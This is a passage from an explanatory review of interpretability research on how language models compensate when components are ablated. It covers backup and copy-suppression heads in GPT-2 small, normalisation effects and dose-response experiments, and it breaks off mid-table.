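These results cannot be compared directly with the 70% from Chinchilla. Pythia-6.9B is about the same size as that model and restored 32%, but McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, used factual prompts and substituted outputs from other texts, while Gupta and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero. On this same task in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson found that most of the damage from zero ablation came from the replacement itself. If that also holds for Pythia, some of the damage that the larger models failed to repair may have come from the zeros rather than from losing the heads' contribution.

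Gupta and colleagues also found compensation when they damaged heads without removing them. They used quantization, a common technique that stores weights with fewer digits so that models take fewer resources to run. In Pythia-410M, a deliberately crude version applied to ten retrieval heads cut their direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. With a better method and direct losses closer to 0.5 logits, 55% of the loss reached the output in the smallest Pythia model and 91% in the largest. In OPT, a model family from Meta, that share rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

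However, the trend with size is less clear in some experiments. When Gupta and colleagues ablated retrieval heads in OPT without matching the damage, both the smallest and the largest model they show still compensated substantially. When they removed a random half of nearly all heads in the Pythia models, average compensation was close to zero at every size. Removing half the heads can also remove the ones that would have compensated.

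There is less evidence from other tasks, but it also suggests partial compensation. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B on finding a piece of information hidden in a long text. As the experimenters disabled more of the heads that were retrieving the information at a given moment, other strong retrieval heads became active, but this made little difference and accuracy still fell sharply.

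*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in an image model with equally large disturbances unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. The amount of compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. This makes it less likely, at least in that model, that compensation is purely a general reaction to any disturbance of a certain size.

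### Compensation that direct effects miss

All the measures based on direct effects count how much of a lost direct contribution comes back, so they reveal little about early layers, which mostly act through later ones. Direct effects also become less reliable the further a component is from the output. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, say this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. They argue that ablation also misleads researchers about why those components change.

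Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, avoid the problem by looking at the vectors that layers add to the residual stream instead of at logits. They compared these vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2 on ordinary text, which means each layer was partly undoing what the layer before it had written. Layers further apart did not show this pattern.

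A similarity of −0.2 is substantial for vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, which have 4,096 entries, because two random vectors of that length almost never have a similarity below −0.1. Patrawala and colleagues also checked whether each layer's tendency to write in certain directions could explain the value. After allowing for this, a typical case was still about three standard deviations from what independent layers would produce.

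They then changed how much of one layer's output the next layer received. The next layer opposed the output more strongly when they doubled it and less strongly when they reduced it, and the relation was nearly linear. When they removed the output completely, the similarity became positive, meaning that the next layer wrote partly in the direction of the missing output. This effect was strongest in the earlier layers, where measures based on direct effects are least informative.

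The experiment shows that a response to ablation can begin in the next layer, long before the logits. It doesn't show how much of the loss the response restores, because cosine similarity compares directions and ignores lengths. Patrawala and colleagues also warn that removing a layer's entire output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the reversal may have a different cause from the everyday corrections. Corrections between neighbouring layers cannot explain all self-repair, because GPT-2, the family in which researchers first discovered backup heads, is one of the two families without them.

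Compensation can happen even inside a single attention head. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the example of a head that divides its attention equally between two positions with the same content and ignores a third. The attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the contents are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If a researcher suppresses the head's attention to the first position, the second gets all the attention, because the weights must add up to one, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if the researcher suppresses attention to both positions.

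Edin and colleagues found this pattern in all the language models they tested, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Rushing and Nanda's formula would not detect it. Suppose an early component's only function is to make the first position attract attention. It has no direct effect, and ablating it does not change the logit, so its self-repair is 0 − 0 = 0, the same as for a component that does nothing.

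## How downstream components compensate

An ablation changes the residual stream, and every later part of the network computes from the changed stream. Compensation has to come from how those later parts respond. Rushing and Nanda divide it among three sources:

self-repair = change in what later heads add + change in what later MLP layers add + effect of the final normalisation.

Normalisation also contributed to the compensation, although it only rescales the residual stream. Researchers had expected nearly all of the compensation to come from the attention heads and MLP layers.

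### Normalisation

Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. In the simplest case, no later head or MLP layer uses the ablated head's output. This is true of heads in the last layer of the Pythia models, because the attention and MLP parts of each layer run in parallel. Ablating such a head removes its direct effect and changes the divisor from S to S′.

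With the old divisor, the new logit would be the old logit plus the change in the head's direct effect. The new divisor multiplies that sum by S/S′. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and the stream gets slightly shorter, so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21, and self-repair is −0.21 − (−0.5) = 0.29. This offsets more than half of the loss, although no other component has changed its output. With a logit of 2 instead of 15, the same ablation lowers the logit by 0.47, and self-repair is only 0.03. For a given change in length, the repair depends mostly on how much the rest of the network contributes to the token's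 logit.

This works only if the ablation shortens the stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it usually does because components often write in similar directions. If the rest of the stream has length 10 and a head adds a vector of length 1 in the same direction, removing the head shortens the stream from 11 to 10. If the head's vector is perpendicular, the length falls only from 10.05 to 10. A replacement from an unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way as the stream, so it does not restore the length. The effect should be largest where a head has a high direct effect, since other components are then probably predicting the same token.

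Rushing and Nanda checked this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. Among the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest, S/S′ was above one for 90.66% under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the model's last layer could even raise the logit of a token that the head had been supporting. But for one head in GPT-2 small, all three kinds of ablation changed the divisor by similar amounts, so zero ablation is not always the most extreme.

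Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which makes the model more confident in whatever it still predicts but restores none of the lost information. With a ratio of 1.02, a gap of 10 logits between two tokens grows by 0.2. If the ablation has pushed the right answer into second place, rescaling cannot return it to first. The factor depends only on the length of the stream, so two heads that write completely different things will cause the same rescaling if removing either one shortens the stream by the same proportion.

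Across many layers of several models, normalisation restored an average of about 30% of a head's direct effect, again on the tokens where that effect was highest. Rushing and Nanda treat this number as evidence that the mechanism matters, and warn against reading it as a precise measurement. Because it is a capped average, it could partly reflect full repair on about 30% of tokens. Individual heads also vary widely. The paper sometimes describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, but Rushing and Nanda measured it as a share of the direct effect.

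Normalisation explains little of how backup heads behave on the Mary and John task. Gong and colleagues repeated the name mover ablation in GPT-2 small with every normalisation divisor fixed at its value in the intact model. The eight backup heads still gained about 80% as much importance after the ablation as they did when the divisors could change.

Ahmad and colleagues found an even smaller role for normalisation in a task where models judge whether statements are true. They examined one compensating neuron in each of three models, and normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the neurons' contributions. However, they replaced the original signal with the signal from an opposite statement instead of deleting it, and this replacement need not shorten the stream. They still recommend controlling for normalisation when an experiment deletes a component.

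### Neurons that stop cancelling

*The Hydra Effect* found that late MLP layers in Chinchilla suppressed the top-ranked token less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, meaning that the later layers erase less because there is less to erase.

In their example, an early component adds x to a token's logit, and a later component that reads this output adds −0.7x, so together they contribute 0.3x. If x is 2, the later component subtracts 1.4 and the logit rises by 0.6. Zero-ablating the early component sets both contributions to zero, so the logit falls by 0.6, although the lost direct effect was 2. Self-repair is therefore −0.6 − (−2) = 1.4. This comes entirely from the later component no longer subtracting 1.4, and no component has taken over the early one's job.

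For this to happen, the later component has to respond to the early one. Suppose instead that a third component, further upstream, causes the early component to add 2 to the logit and the later one to subtract 1.4. Ablating the early component would then leave the subtraction in place, and the logit would fall by the full 2. Rushing and Nanda do not count this as erasure, even though both contributions are the same in the intact model as they would be in a case of erasure.

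To find which parts of an MLP layer compensate, they ablated head 10.11, just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They selected the 2% of tokens where that layer compensated most and, for each one, picked out the neuron that compensated most. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the logit on these tokens, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the neurons that lowered it.

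A few neurons often account for much of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in each of four models and measured the response of every neuron in the final MLP layer, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. In Llama-7B, where this layer has 11,008 neurons, the most responsive neuron restored at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 in more than 40% of cases. The neurons that compensated most were typically erasing neurons in GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, but in Llama-7B only the top one was.

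These numbers make the mechanism look simpler than it is. The largest of thousands of changes will usually be big, even if the changes are mostly noise. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons barely respond, while the other 40% make small changes that largely cancel but are not negligible in total. The top neurons' contributions can therefore add up to more than the whole layer restores.

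The neurons that compensate also differ from one prompt to another. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each of the most strongly repaired tokens. No neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of these tokens. Within a single prompt, though, the same neurons often kept responding. They suggest that these may be suppression neurons, which each lower the scores of a group of related words.

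That would make anti-erasure specific to what the ablation removed. A neuron that suppresses one group of words would suppress them less when a head that predicts those words is ablated, but would not change when the ablated head predicts other words. The variation between prompts fits this explanation, but Rushing and Nanda did not determine which inputs each neuron responds to. McGrath and colleagues also point out that the MLP layers that perform erasure may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, because these layers respond to the model's own computations.

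### A head that suppresses repeated words

Researchers know much more about one attention head that does something similar. This is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name mover heads. *Copy Suppression*, by Callum McDougall and colleagues, traces its behaviour on the Mary and John task to something it does in all kinds of text:

1. Earlier components predict that the next word will be one that has already appeared in the text.
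2. Head 10.7 reads this prediction from the stream and attends to the earlier occurrence of the word.
3. The head lowers that word's logit.

For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues tested the third step using the head's weights. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would add to each logit if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

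For the second step, they built a query from the vector that represents predicting a given token and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The best match was the predicted token itself for 95.7% of the vocabulary. The match was much weaker when the query represented a token the model had just read, so the head does not simply attend to repeats of the current token.

The weights show what the head can do. To measure how much of its actual behaviour this covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does and ran the model on ordinary web text. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowers each token's own score. They then measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved from the original ones, and compared this with the effect of mean-ablating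 the head's entire direct contribution. The restricted head moved the predictions 23.1% as far as full ablation did, so copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's direct effect.

This number depends on how one measures the change. When McDougall and colleagues used the absolute change in the model's loss instead, the share was 45%. Their procedure also explained more than half of the effect of many other heads, so a score above 50% is weak evidence of copy suppression, although head 10.7 scored highest. They also do not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly, which leaves a gap in its specification. The description "lowers the score of words that earlier components predict" gives the direction of the head's effect but no limit on its size.

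Copy suppression leads to self-repair because it depends on an earlier prediction. On the Mary and John task, the name movers predict "Mary", and heads 10.7 and 11.10 then attend to "Mary" and lower its score. McDougall and colleagues replaced only the signal that these two heads receive from the name movers with its value on sentences with three different names. Without the name movers' prediction, both heads attended almost equally to the two names. On average, head 10.7 gave "Mary" 0.08 more of its attention than "John", and head 11.10 gave it 0.0006 more.

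McDougall and colleagues then ablated the name movers and added up the changes in direct effect across all later heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. The 30% for normalisation is a share of a single head's direct effect on ordinary text, so the two figures are not comparable.

Gong and colleagues also added up what the heads contribute to the logit difference before and after the name mover ablation:

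| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| All other heads, including the negative ones | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backup heads gain about 1.1 logits and the other heads about 1.2, so roughly half of the compensation comes from heads that researchers did not label as backups. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) provides similar evidence. It describes ablations of the name movers, backup heads and negative heads in different combinations, in which the name movers and negative heads interacted most strongly.

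Head 10.7 stands out even more in the experiments of Ahmad and colleagues. They gradually replaced the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 with the signal for the other name, and measured how each later head's contribution changed. The change for head 10.7 was seven times as large as for any other head. Their measurements also include each head's effects through later components, while the 39% covers only direct effects.

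The compensating heads also affect one another, so how head 11.10 responds to a missing name mover depends on what head 10.7 does. Both heads suppress copied words, but 11.10 runs one layer later, so it has less to suppress when 10.7 has already acted. McDougall and colleagues found that 10.7's effect on 11.10 accounts for up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's loss. Ahmad and colleagues found that 11.10 reads the name movers largely through 10.7. When they replaced 10.7's output along with the name movers', so that 10.7 could not respond on its own, 11.10's response became nearly four times as large.

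Compensation through copy suppression depends on what the ablation removed. Head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less because a prediction of "Mary" has gone, and a loss that shortened the residual stream vector without changing the prediction would not have the same effect. But losing suppression can only raise a negative contribution to zero, and after Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, head 10.7 began to favour the right answer. To do that, it has to lower "John" more than "Mary", which the missing prediction of "Mary" does not explain by itself.

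### Backup heads that attend to names again

Backup heads increase their support for the right answer. They also respond to the name movers' output through their attention, but in the opposite direction from the negative heads:

| Later heads | While the name movers predict "Mary" | After the name movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend more to "Mary" and lower its score | Attend less to "Mary" and lower its score less |
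| Backup heads | Attend less to "Mary" and copy it little | Attend more to "Mary" and copy it more |

Both changes raise the logit difference. McDougall and colleagues found the two patterns in the weights by multiplying, for 141 names, the matrix that determines what a name mover writes by the matrix that determines where a later head attends. When a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend more to that name and the backup heads attend less to it.

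Ahmad and colleagues add some evidence that the name movers influence later heads through those heads' queries. For ten late heads, they compared the direction in which the name movers write with the directions that each head reads. Heads whose query weights lined up better with the name movers' output also responded more strongly when that output changed, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Keys and values showed no such relation. This makes sense, since queries determine what a head attends to, but ten heads from one model is a small sample.

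The backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 whose removal was most similar to removing the name movers in the damage done, the size of the change in the model's output, and the layers affected. After removing each set, they ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance had grown. When the name movers were missing, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. When a matched set was missing, it did so only about 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A general reaction to damage would have produced similar rankings in both cases.

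Researchers disagree about which of the eight heads behave like backups. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), a study of how a component's measured effect depends on other components, found the expected pattern in only five heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10). But Ahmad and colleagues found that 10.1 and 10.6 did not respond measurably to the name movers in the main version of their experiment. When they changed the reference point for measuring a head's contribution, all the backup heads they could test responded.

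It is also unclear what the backup heads read, though most of the signal must lie outside the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". That direction is the obvious candidate because it could indicate that an earlier head had already produced the answer. McDougall and colleagues removed it from the name movers' output, but only in the version that later heads use to form their queries. This made little difference to what most backup heads contributed.

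McDougall and colleagues got the same result in a second experiment, in which they added different amounts of name mover 9.9's output to the later heads' queries. Adding more of the "Mary" direction alone made the negative heads attend more to "Mary", as copy suppression predicts, but it did not reliably make the backup heads attend less to it. Even for head 10.7, the other directions in the name movers' output matter slightly more than the "Mary" direction. McDougall and colleagues do not know what these other directions represent.

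Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head may write a signal that its task is complete. Several heads might be able to copy the name, and the signal from the first to do so would stop later ones from copying it too. If a researcher ablated the first head, the signal would disappear and a later head would copy the name. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names, which supports this idea. The backup heads also copy names in some ordinary texts without any ablation.

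Rushing and Nanda also found that some heads contribute less to the correct token when they receive their own output. They added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium back into the residual stream that this head reads, and the more they added, the less the head contributed. Other heads did the opposite and contributed more. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. If this is right, a "task complete" signal could apply only to some of the jobs that heads do.

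## Whether compensation is a reaction or a fixed coupling

Ablating the name movers in GPT-2 small makes the backup heads copy more and the negative heads suppress less. Later components might react to damage by switching to a different behavior when an earlier component's output is missing. Or their contributions might always depend on that output, in which case ablation only reveals a coupling that was already active in the intact model.

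Compensation could be a reaction or a fixed coupling even though the weights are fixed, because an ablation changes a later component's input but not the function it computes. The question is whether the later component also responds to ordinary variation in the earlier one's output, or only to its loss.

A standard ablation can't show whether compensation is a reaction or a fixed coupling, because it measures a component only with the earlier signal intact and with it removed. For example, a later component might contribute −1 to the right answer in the intact model and 0.5 when the signal is gone. With half the signal left, a component that switches on only after a complete loss would still contribute −1, while one that responds in proportion would contribute −0.25, halfway between −1 and 0.5. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps, and they conclude that compensation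 comes from couplings that are already active in the intact model.

### Ablations as doses

They asked four models, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement, such as "Paris is in France", had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact, such as "Paris is in Spain". The score was the average logit for different spellings of the right verdict minus the same average for the wrong verdict. They kept only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, leaving 478 to 598 pairs per model.

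In each model, much of the verdict depends on one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement reduced the score by 53% to 57%.

A core neuron's activations on the two partner statements define a scale on which any replacement value has a place. Let m be the midpoint of the two activations, and let Δ be the contrast, meaning the activation on the partner statement minus the activation on the statement the model is reading. Replacing the activation with a value v then amounts to a dose of

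λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. The midpoint is 5. If the model is reading the true statement, the contrast is 4 − 6 = −2, and the doses are:

| Value given to the neuron | Dose | Effect on the neuron's signal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (its own activation) | 1 | Unchanged |
| 5 (mean ablation, if the average is 5) | 0 | No longer separates true from false |
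| 4 (its activation on the partner) | −1 | Inverted |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −5 | Far beyond inverted |

Here zero ablation pushes the neuron five times as far towards "false" as the false statement itself does, so it does much more than delete the neuron's signal. If the input is the false statement, the contrast is +2 and zero ablation gives a dose of +5, which strongly exaggerates the neuron's original signal.

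Mean ablation is close to a dose of 0 on average, but not for every pair. If another pair gives activations of 5.5 and 5.1, the midpoint is 5.3, and replacing 5.5 with the overall average of 5 is a dose of 2 × 0.3 / (−0.4) = −1.5. Smaller contrasts give larger doses, and some mean ablations in the experiment reached a dose of size 5.1. Resample ablation is closer to a coin toss between doses near 1 and −1. A replacement from another statement with the same verdict is usually a dose near 1 and changes little, while one from a statement with the opposite verdict is a dose near −1.

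In all three standard ablations, the data determine the dose, which differs from one text to the next. This could explain part of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair, because even a component with a perfectly regular response would look erratic if each ablation gave it a different dose.

### Counterweights and relays

To find the components that respond to the core, Ahmad and colleagues looked for parts of the network that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". Most were neurons, and the rest were smaller parts of attention heads and MLP layers. Each part, which they call a direction, adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by a number that depends on the text. They chose the directions from the weights alone, before running any doses.

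They then measured what each direction contributed at each dose. They set the core to a given dose and replaced the direction's value with its value on the partner statement when the core is at the same dose. The contribution is positive if this lowers the score, meaning the direction was supporting the right verdict, and negative if it raises the score, meaning the direction was opposing it. The measurement includes the direction's effects through later components.

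For most directions, the contribution E changed almost in a straight line with the dose:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The number γ is the slope, which shows how strongly the direction responds to the core. The number "own" is what it contributes at dose 0, when the core carries no information about the verdict. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the direction contributes

- 0.5 − 1.5 × 1 = −1 in the intact model,
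- 0.5 − 1.5 × 0 = 0.5 when the core is neutral, and
- 0.5 − 1.5 × (−1) = 2 when the core's signal is inverted.

After a mean ablation, a component that had opposed the answer would begin to support it. This would look like a rescue, although the component followed the same line throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

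One neuron near the end of the Qwen model has an own value of about −1.8 and a slope of about −1.2. It lowers the score by nearly 3 in the intact model and by only 0.5 when the core's signal is inverted, so it compensates by opposing the verdict less, but still opposes it. This is common. Ahmad and colleagues located the dose at which the contribution changes sign for 53 directions with reliable slopes. For 32 of them, that dose lay beyond −1, where the core neurons have more extreme values than the partner statement would give them. The most striking result, opponents turning into supporters, therefore happens mostly outside the range in which the team tested the law.

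The amount of compensation also differs a lot between models. When the core's signal was inverted, a single neuron in Gemma restored 17% of the loss on true statements and 25% on false ones. The most responsive neuron in Llama supplied less than 2% of the remaining score on true statements.

### How well the line fits

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the remaining 13 directions, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. These proportions apply only to directions that write words about truth and falsity, so they don't show how common counterweights are in the network as a whole.

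Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses 1, 0 and −1, then tested them by running the models at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance in the new measurements. This accuracy required separate own values for true and false statements. With a single value, the lines for Mistral predicted worse than a simple average.

The response in these tests is gradual but not exactly linear. Joining the two neighbouring measurements with a straight segment gave about a quarter of the squared error of the fitted line, and a curve through the three original points gave about a sixth. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the line no longer fits.

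The results are evidence against a component whose contribution stays the same as in the intact model until the signal is gone. Switching could still produce them, because the measurements are averages over hundreds of statements. If each statement had its own threshold, the average could change gradually even though the component switched abruptly on every one. Ahmad and colleagues also cannot rule out components that have no coupling in the intact model and become active only under ablation. Finding such dormant backups would require a different kind of search.

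The slopes seem to reflect something built into the network during training. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector a core neuron writes with the vectors each later direction reads. Directions with better alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. However, alignment does not reveal the sign of the slope, so it cannot distinguish counterweights from relays. It also predicts how much a direction contributes in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope's steepness. The same directions responded in the base versions of all four models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

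In the three models with two core neurons, changing both neurons at low doses affected later directions by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Independent linear couplings would have produced exactly the sum, so they don't fully explain the result. A direction's response to one core neuron therefore depends on the other's activation.

### The same test on GPT-2 small

On the Mary and John task, Ahmad and colleagues used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and gave them doses of the signal for the other name. Ten of the previously identified heads come late enough to respond, and seven of them followed the law, all as counterweights. The slope was −0.89 for head 10.7, the copy suppression head, and at most 0.13 in magnitude for the others.

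Head 11.10, which reads the name movers largely through 10.7, was an exception. Its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed, but it followed a straight line once 10.7 was part of the core. The seemingly irregular reaction was a regular one combined with the response of 10.7.

As a control, they also fitted lines to heads that the core cannot influence, and none had a reliable slope. But this result depends on including the measurements from the intact model. Without them, one of these heads had a reliable slope, and two of the heads that the core can influence lost theirs.

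The experiment changes which name the name movers copy, but not whether they copy one. At dose 0, their output is the average of their outputs for "Mary" and "John". Rushing and Nanda suggested that heads like these might also write a signal that the task is complete. That signal would presumably be about the same for both names and remain at every dose, so the experiment cannot show how the backup heads respond when it disappears, as it would in a real knockout. This may be why the backup heads' slopes are so small, although together they gained about 1.1 logits when Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers. The case for a fixed coupling is therefore much better for head 10.7 than for the backup heads.

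All of this evidence comes from one true-or-false task and one name task, and the researchers measured only the model's next token in each. Longer answers might involve different couplings.

### Two figures for normalisation

Ahmad and colleagues' 4.5% ceiling on the role of normalisation does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30%. The 30% is a share of an ablated head's direct effect and includes the effect on the token's entire logit, whereas the 4.5% is a share of the change in a single neuron's contribution.

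Suppose an ablation causes the normalisation to scale everything up by 2%. A token with a high logit then gains enough to make up for much of a lost direct effect. But a neuron that contributed −1 now contributes −1.02, so if its measured contribution rose to 0.5, the scaling explains none of that rise, which is in the opposite direction.

The interventions also differ, since deleting a signal usually shortens the residual stream, while replacing it with its opposite may not. The 4.5% comes from the most extreme dose Ahmad and colleagues tried, −7, where the stream had grown longer and normalisation scaled the Qwen neuron's contribution down by 11%. At a dose of −1, the share never exceeded 0.6%. Normalisation is therefore unlikely to produce the counterweights, but the low figure is no reason to revise the 30%.

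### Why models might have these couplings

Developers don't normally ablate a model in use, so *The Hydra Effect* points out that the ability to withstand ablation looks like a waste of parameters. Compensation doesn't require dropout, which Wang and colleagues suggested as its cause. DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without any form of dropout, including the variants that skip whole layers, and the model still compensates. Dropout could still increase compensation in the models that use it, and testing this would require comparing models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

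McGrath and colleagues propose that something similar to dropout may happen by itself during training. Some weight updates might break a component for a while. A network whose other components could make up for the loss would lose less performance, so training might favour such networks. The benefit of this "natural dropout" would come during training, and compensation would be left over from it afterwards. They stress that this is a conjecture. Copies of a model saved during training could show whether components break like this and whether compensation develops in response.

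Both ideas assume that compensation exists to protect against damage. If the couplings are always active, they may exist for another reason. Copy suppression, for instance, affects an intact model's predictions on ordinary text, and compensation is a by-product. Ahmad and colleagues do not explain what their counterweights are for, so it is still unclear why training would produce neurons that oppose a correct verdict.

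Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream contains a running guess at the next token, and each layer reduces the remaining error. If an early head fails to copy a name, a later head that can copy names will reduce the error this leaves. The later head would be doing its normal work, so the model would need no special mechanism for handling damage.

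This fits the observations that the right token's logit often builds up over several layers and that models can still be fairly accurate when researchers remove the last layer. It also fits the corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found between neighbouring layers.

Rushing and Nanda found cases in which backup heads copied names in ordinary text, without any ablation, which suggests that these heads are not only spares for when the name movers fail. They argue that on the Mary and John task, the name movers act first, so the backup heads contribute little. This would also explain why the backup heads copy names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

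This evidence is incomplete because Rushing and Nanda don't report how often backup heads copy names in ordinary text. Their account requires the name movers to run before the backup heads, but backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 don't run after any of the name movers.

Other observations count against iterative inference as a general account. Rushing and Nanda suggest that previous token heads and induction heads, which do not seem to be repaired, may do work so basic that the same heads always perform it. Circuits with several steps, such as the one that leads through the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, are also difficult to account for, because a later layer can repeat a failed middle step only if enough layers remain to use the result. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for final steps, such as copying a name into the answer, than for earlier steps.

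Iterative inference is also consistent with both readings of compensation. A head that copies a name when the name is still missing could respond gradually to how much is missing, or it could switch on at some threshold.

### Unnatural activations

Some compensation may have no function at all. An ablation can put a model into an internal state that no text would produce, and nothing in training made the model behave sensibly in such states. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but changed their minds when they saw how much of it was a side effect of the rescaling done by normalisation. They warn that other cases of self-repair might be equally uninteresting. They recommend holding the normalisation fixed, avoiding zero ablation, or replacing only the signal that passes from one component to another instead of a component's whole output.

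Li and Janson's results on spoofing suggest that this objection is serious for zero ablation. It is weaker for the experiments with doses between −1 and 1, which keep each core neuron between its values on two real statements. Later components respond in that range too, so extreme values cannot be the only cause of the response.

However, ordinary text would hardly ever produce this combination of values. At a dose of −1, a model reading a true statement has core neurons with the activations for a false one, while the neurons beside and before them still have the activations for a true one.

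### Recovery from corrupted text

Researchers can avoid unnatural mixtures by damaging the text instead of the network, because every internal state then comes from a real input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small transformers without MLP layers to continue error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then blanked out or replaced some of the numbers in new sequences without changing the right answer. The larger model, with ten layers, still got about half of the answers right when 40% of the numbers were corrupted.

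They also corrupted questions by deleting, replacing or misspelling words or by inserting irrelevant sentences, then gave them to five language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy fell steadily as the corruption increased. Deletions and replacements reduced accuracy the most, and irrelevant sentences the least.

To find where the recovery happens, Garg and Beck ran the models on corrupted inputs and restored the clean activations at selected positions. In the first layer of the ten-layer model, restoring a corrupted position changed the logit of the right answer about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. A few layers later the pattern had reversed, and restoring the corrupted positions made almost no difference. By then, any information from those positions that was still required for the answer had moved to other positions. In the last layers, nearly all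 of the effect was at the position where the model predicts the next token. The language models showed the same sequence, though the depth of the reversal varied by task.

No particular group of heads seems to be responsible. When Garg and Beck ablated four, six or all eight heads in one layer of a small transformer, accuracy on corrupted sequences changed little. This result is averaged over the choice of layer, so it could hide one layer that matters much more than the others.

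Garg and Beck also tested how close to linear the model's response to corruption is. They moved its internal state step by step from the clean value to the corrupted value, and compared the change in the logit with a straight-line prediction based on the slope at the clean state. For small steps, the prediction was good whether or not the model recovered. Over the whole distance, the prediction's error was several times as large for inputs on which the model failed as for those on which it recovered. The model originally got half of the answers right at 40% corruption. Training it further on sequences in which half of the numbers were corrupt raised that level to 90% and made its response more nearly linear.

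This resembles the dose experiments, in which later components respond almost linearly to moderate changes but not to extreme ones. The resemblance is loose because Ahmad and colleagues measured how individual directions respond to a core neuron, whereas Garg and Beck measured how the final score responds to a change in the whole residual stream at one position.

The small transformers show that a model can handle missing information without being trained on damaged inputs. This makes it less surprising that networks also handle missing components without being trained to. The language models are weaker evidence that such training is unnecessary, since their training text probably contained many misspellings and missing words.

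A model may also recover from corrupted text without compensation between components. If 40% of the numbers in a 100-number sequence that follows a simple rule are corrupted, the remaining 60 are more than enough to work out the rule. The same heads could then find the answer from those numbers in the same way. Garg and Beck treat this recovery as related to self-repair but distinct from it. Showing a closer connection would require measuring single components. If fixed couplings cause both, the slopes that Ahmad and colleagues measured should also predict how the same neurons respond to a statement with some of its words missing.

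## Finding components that matter only after another is removed

Most ablation studies test components one at a time. This works poorly when one component can compensate for the loss of another, because removing either alone has little effect on performance. A component that contributes nothing until another is removed is even harder to find, since in the intact model it looks like a component that plays no part in the task. Finding it requires testing at least two components together.

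### Two parts that cover for each other

Suppose a score is 2 as long as part A or part B works, and 0 if neither does:

| Part A | Part B | Score | Damage |
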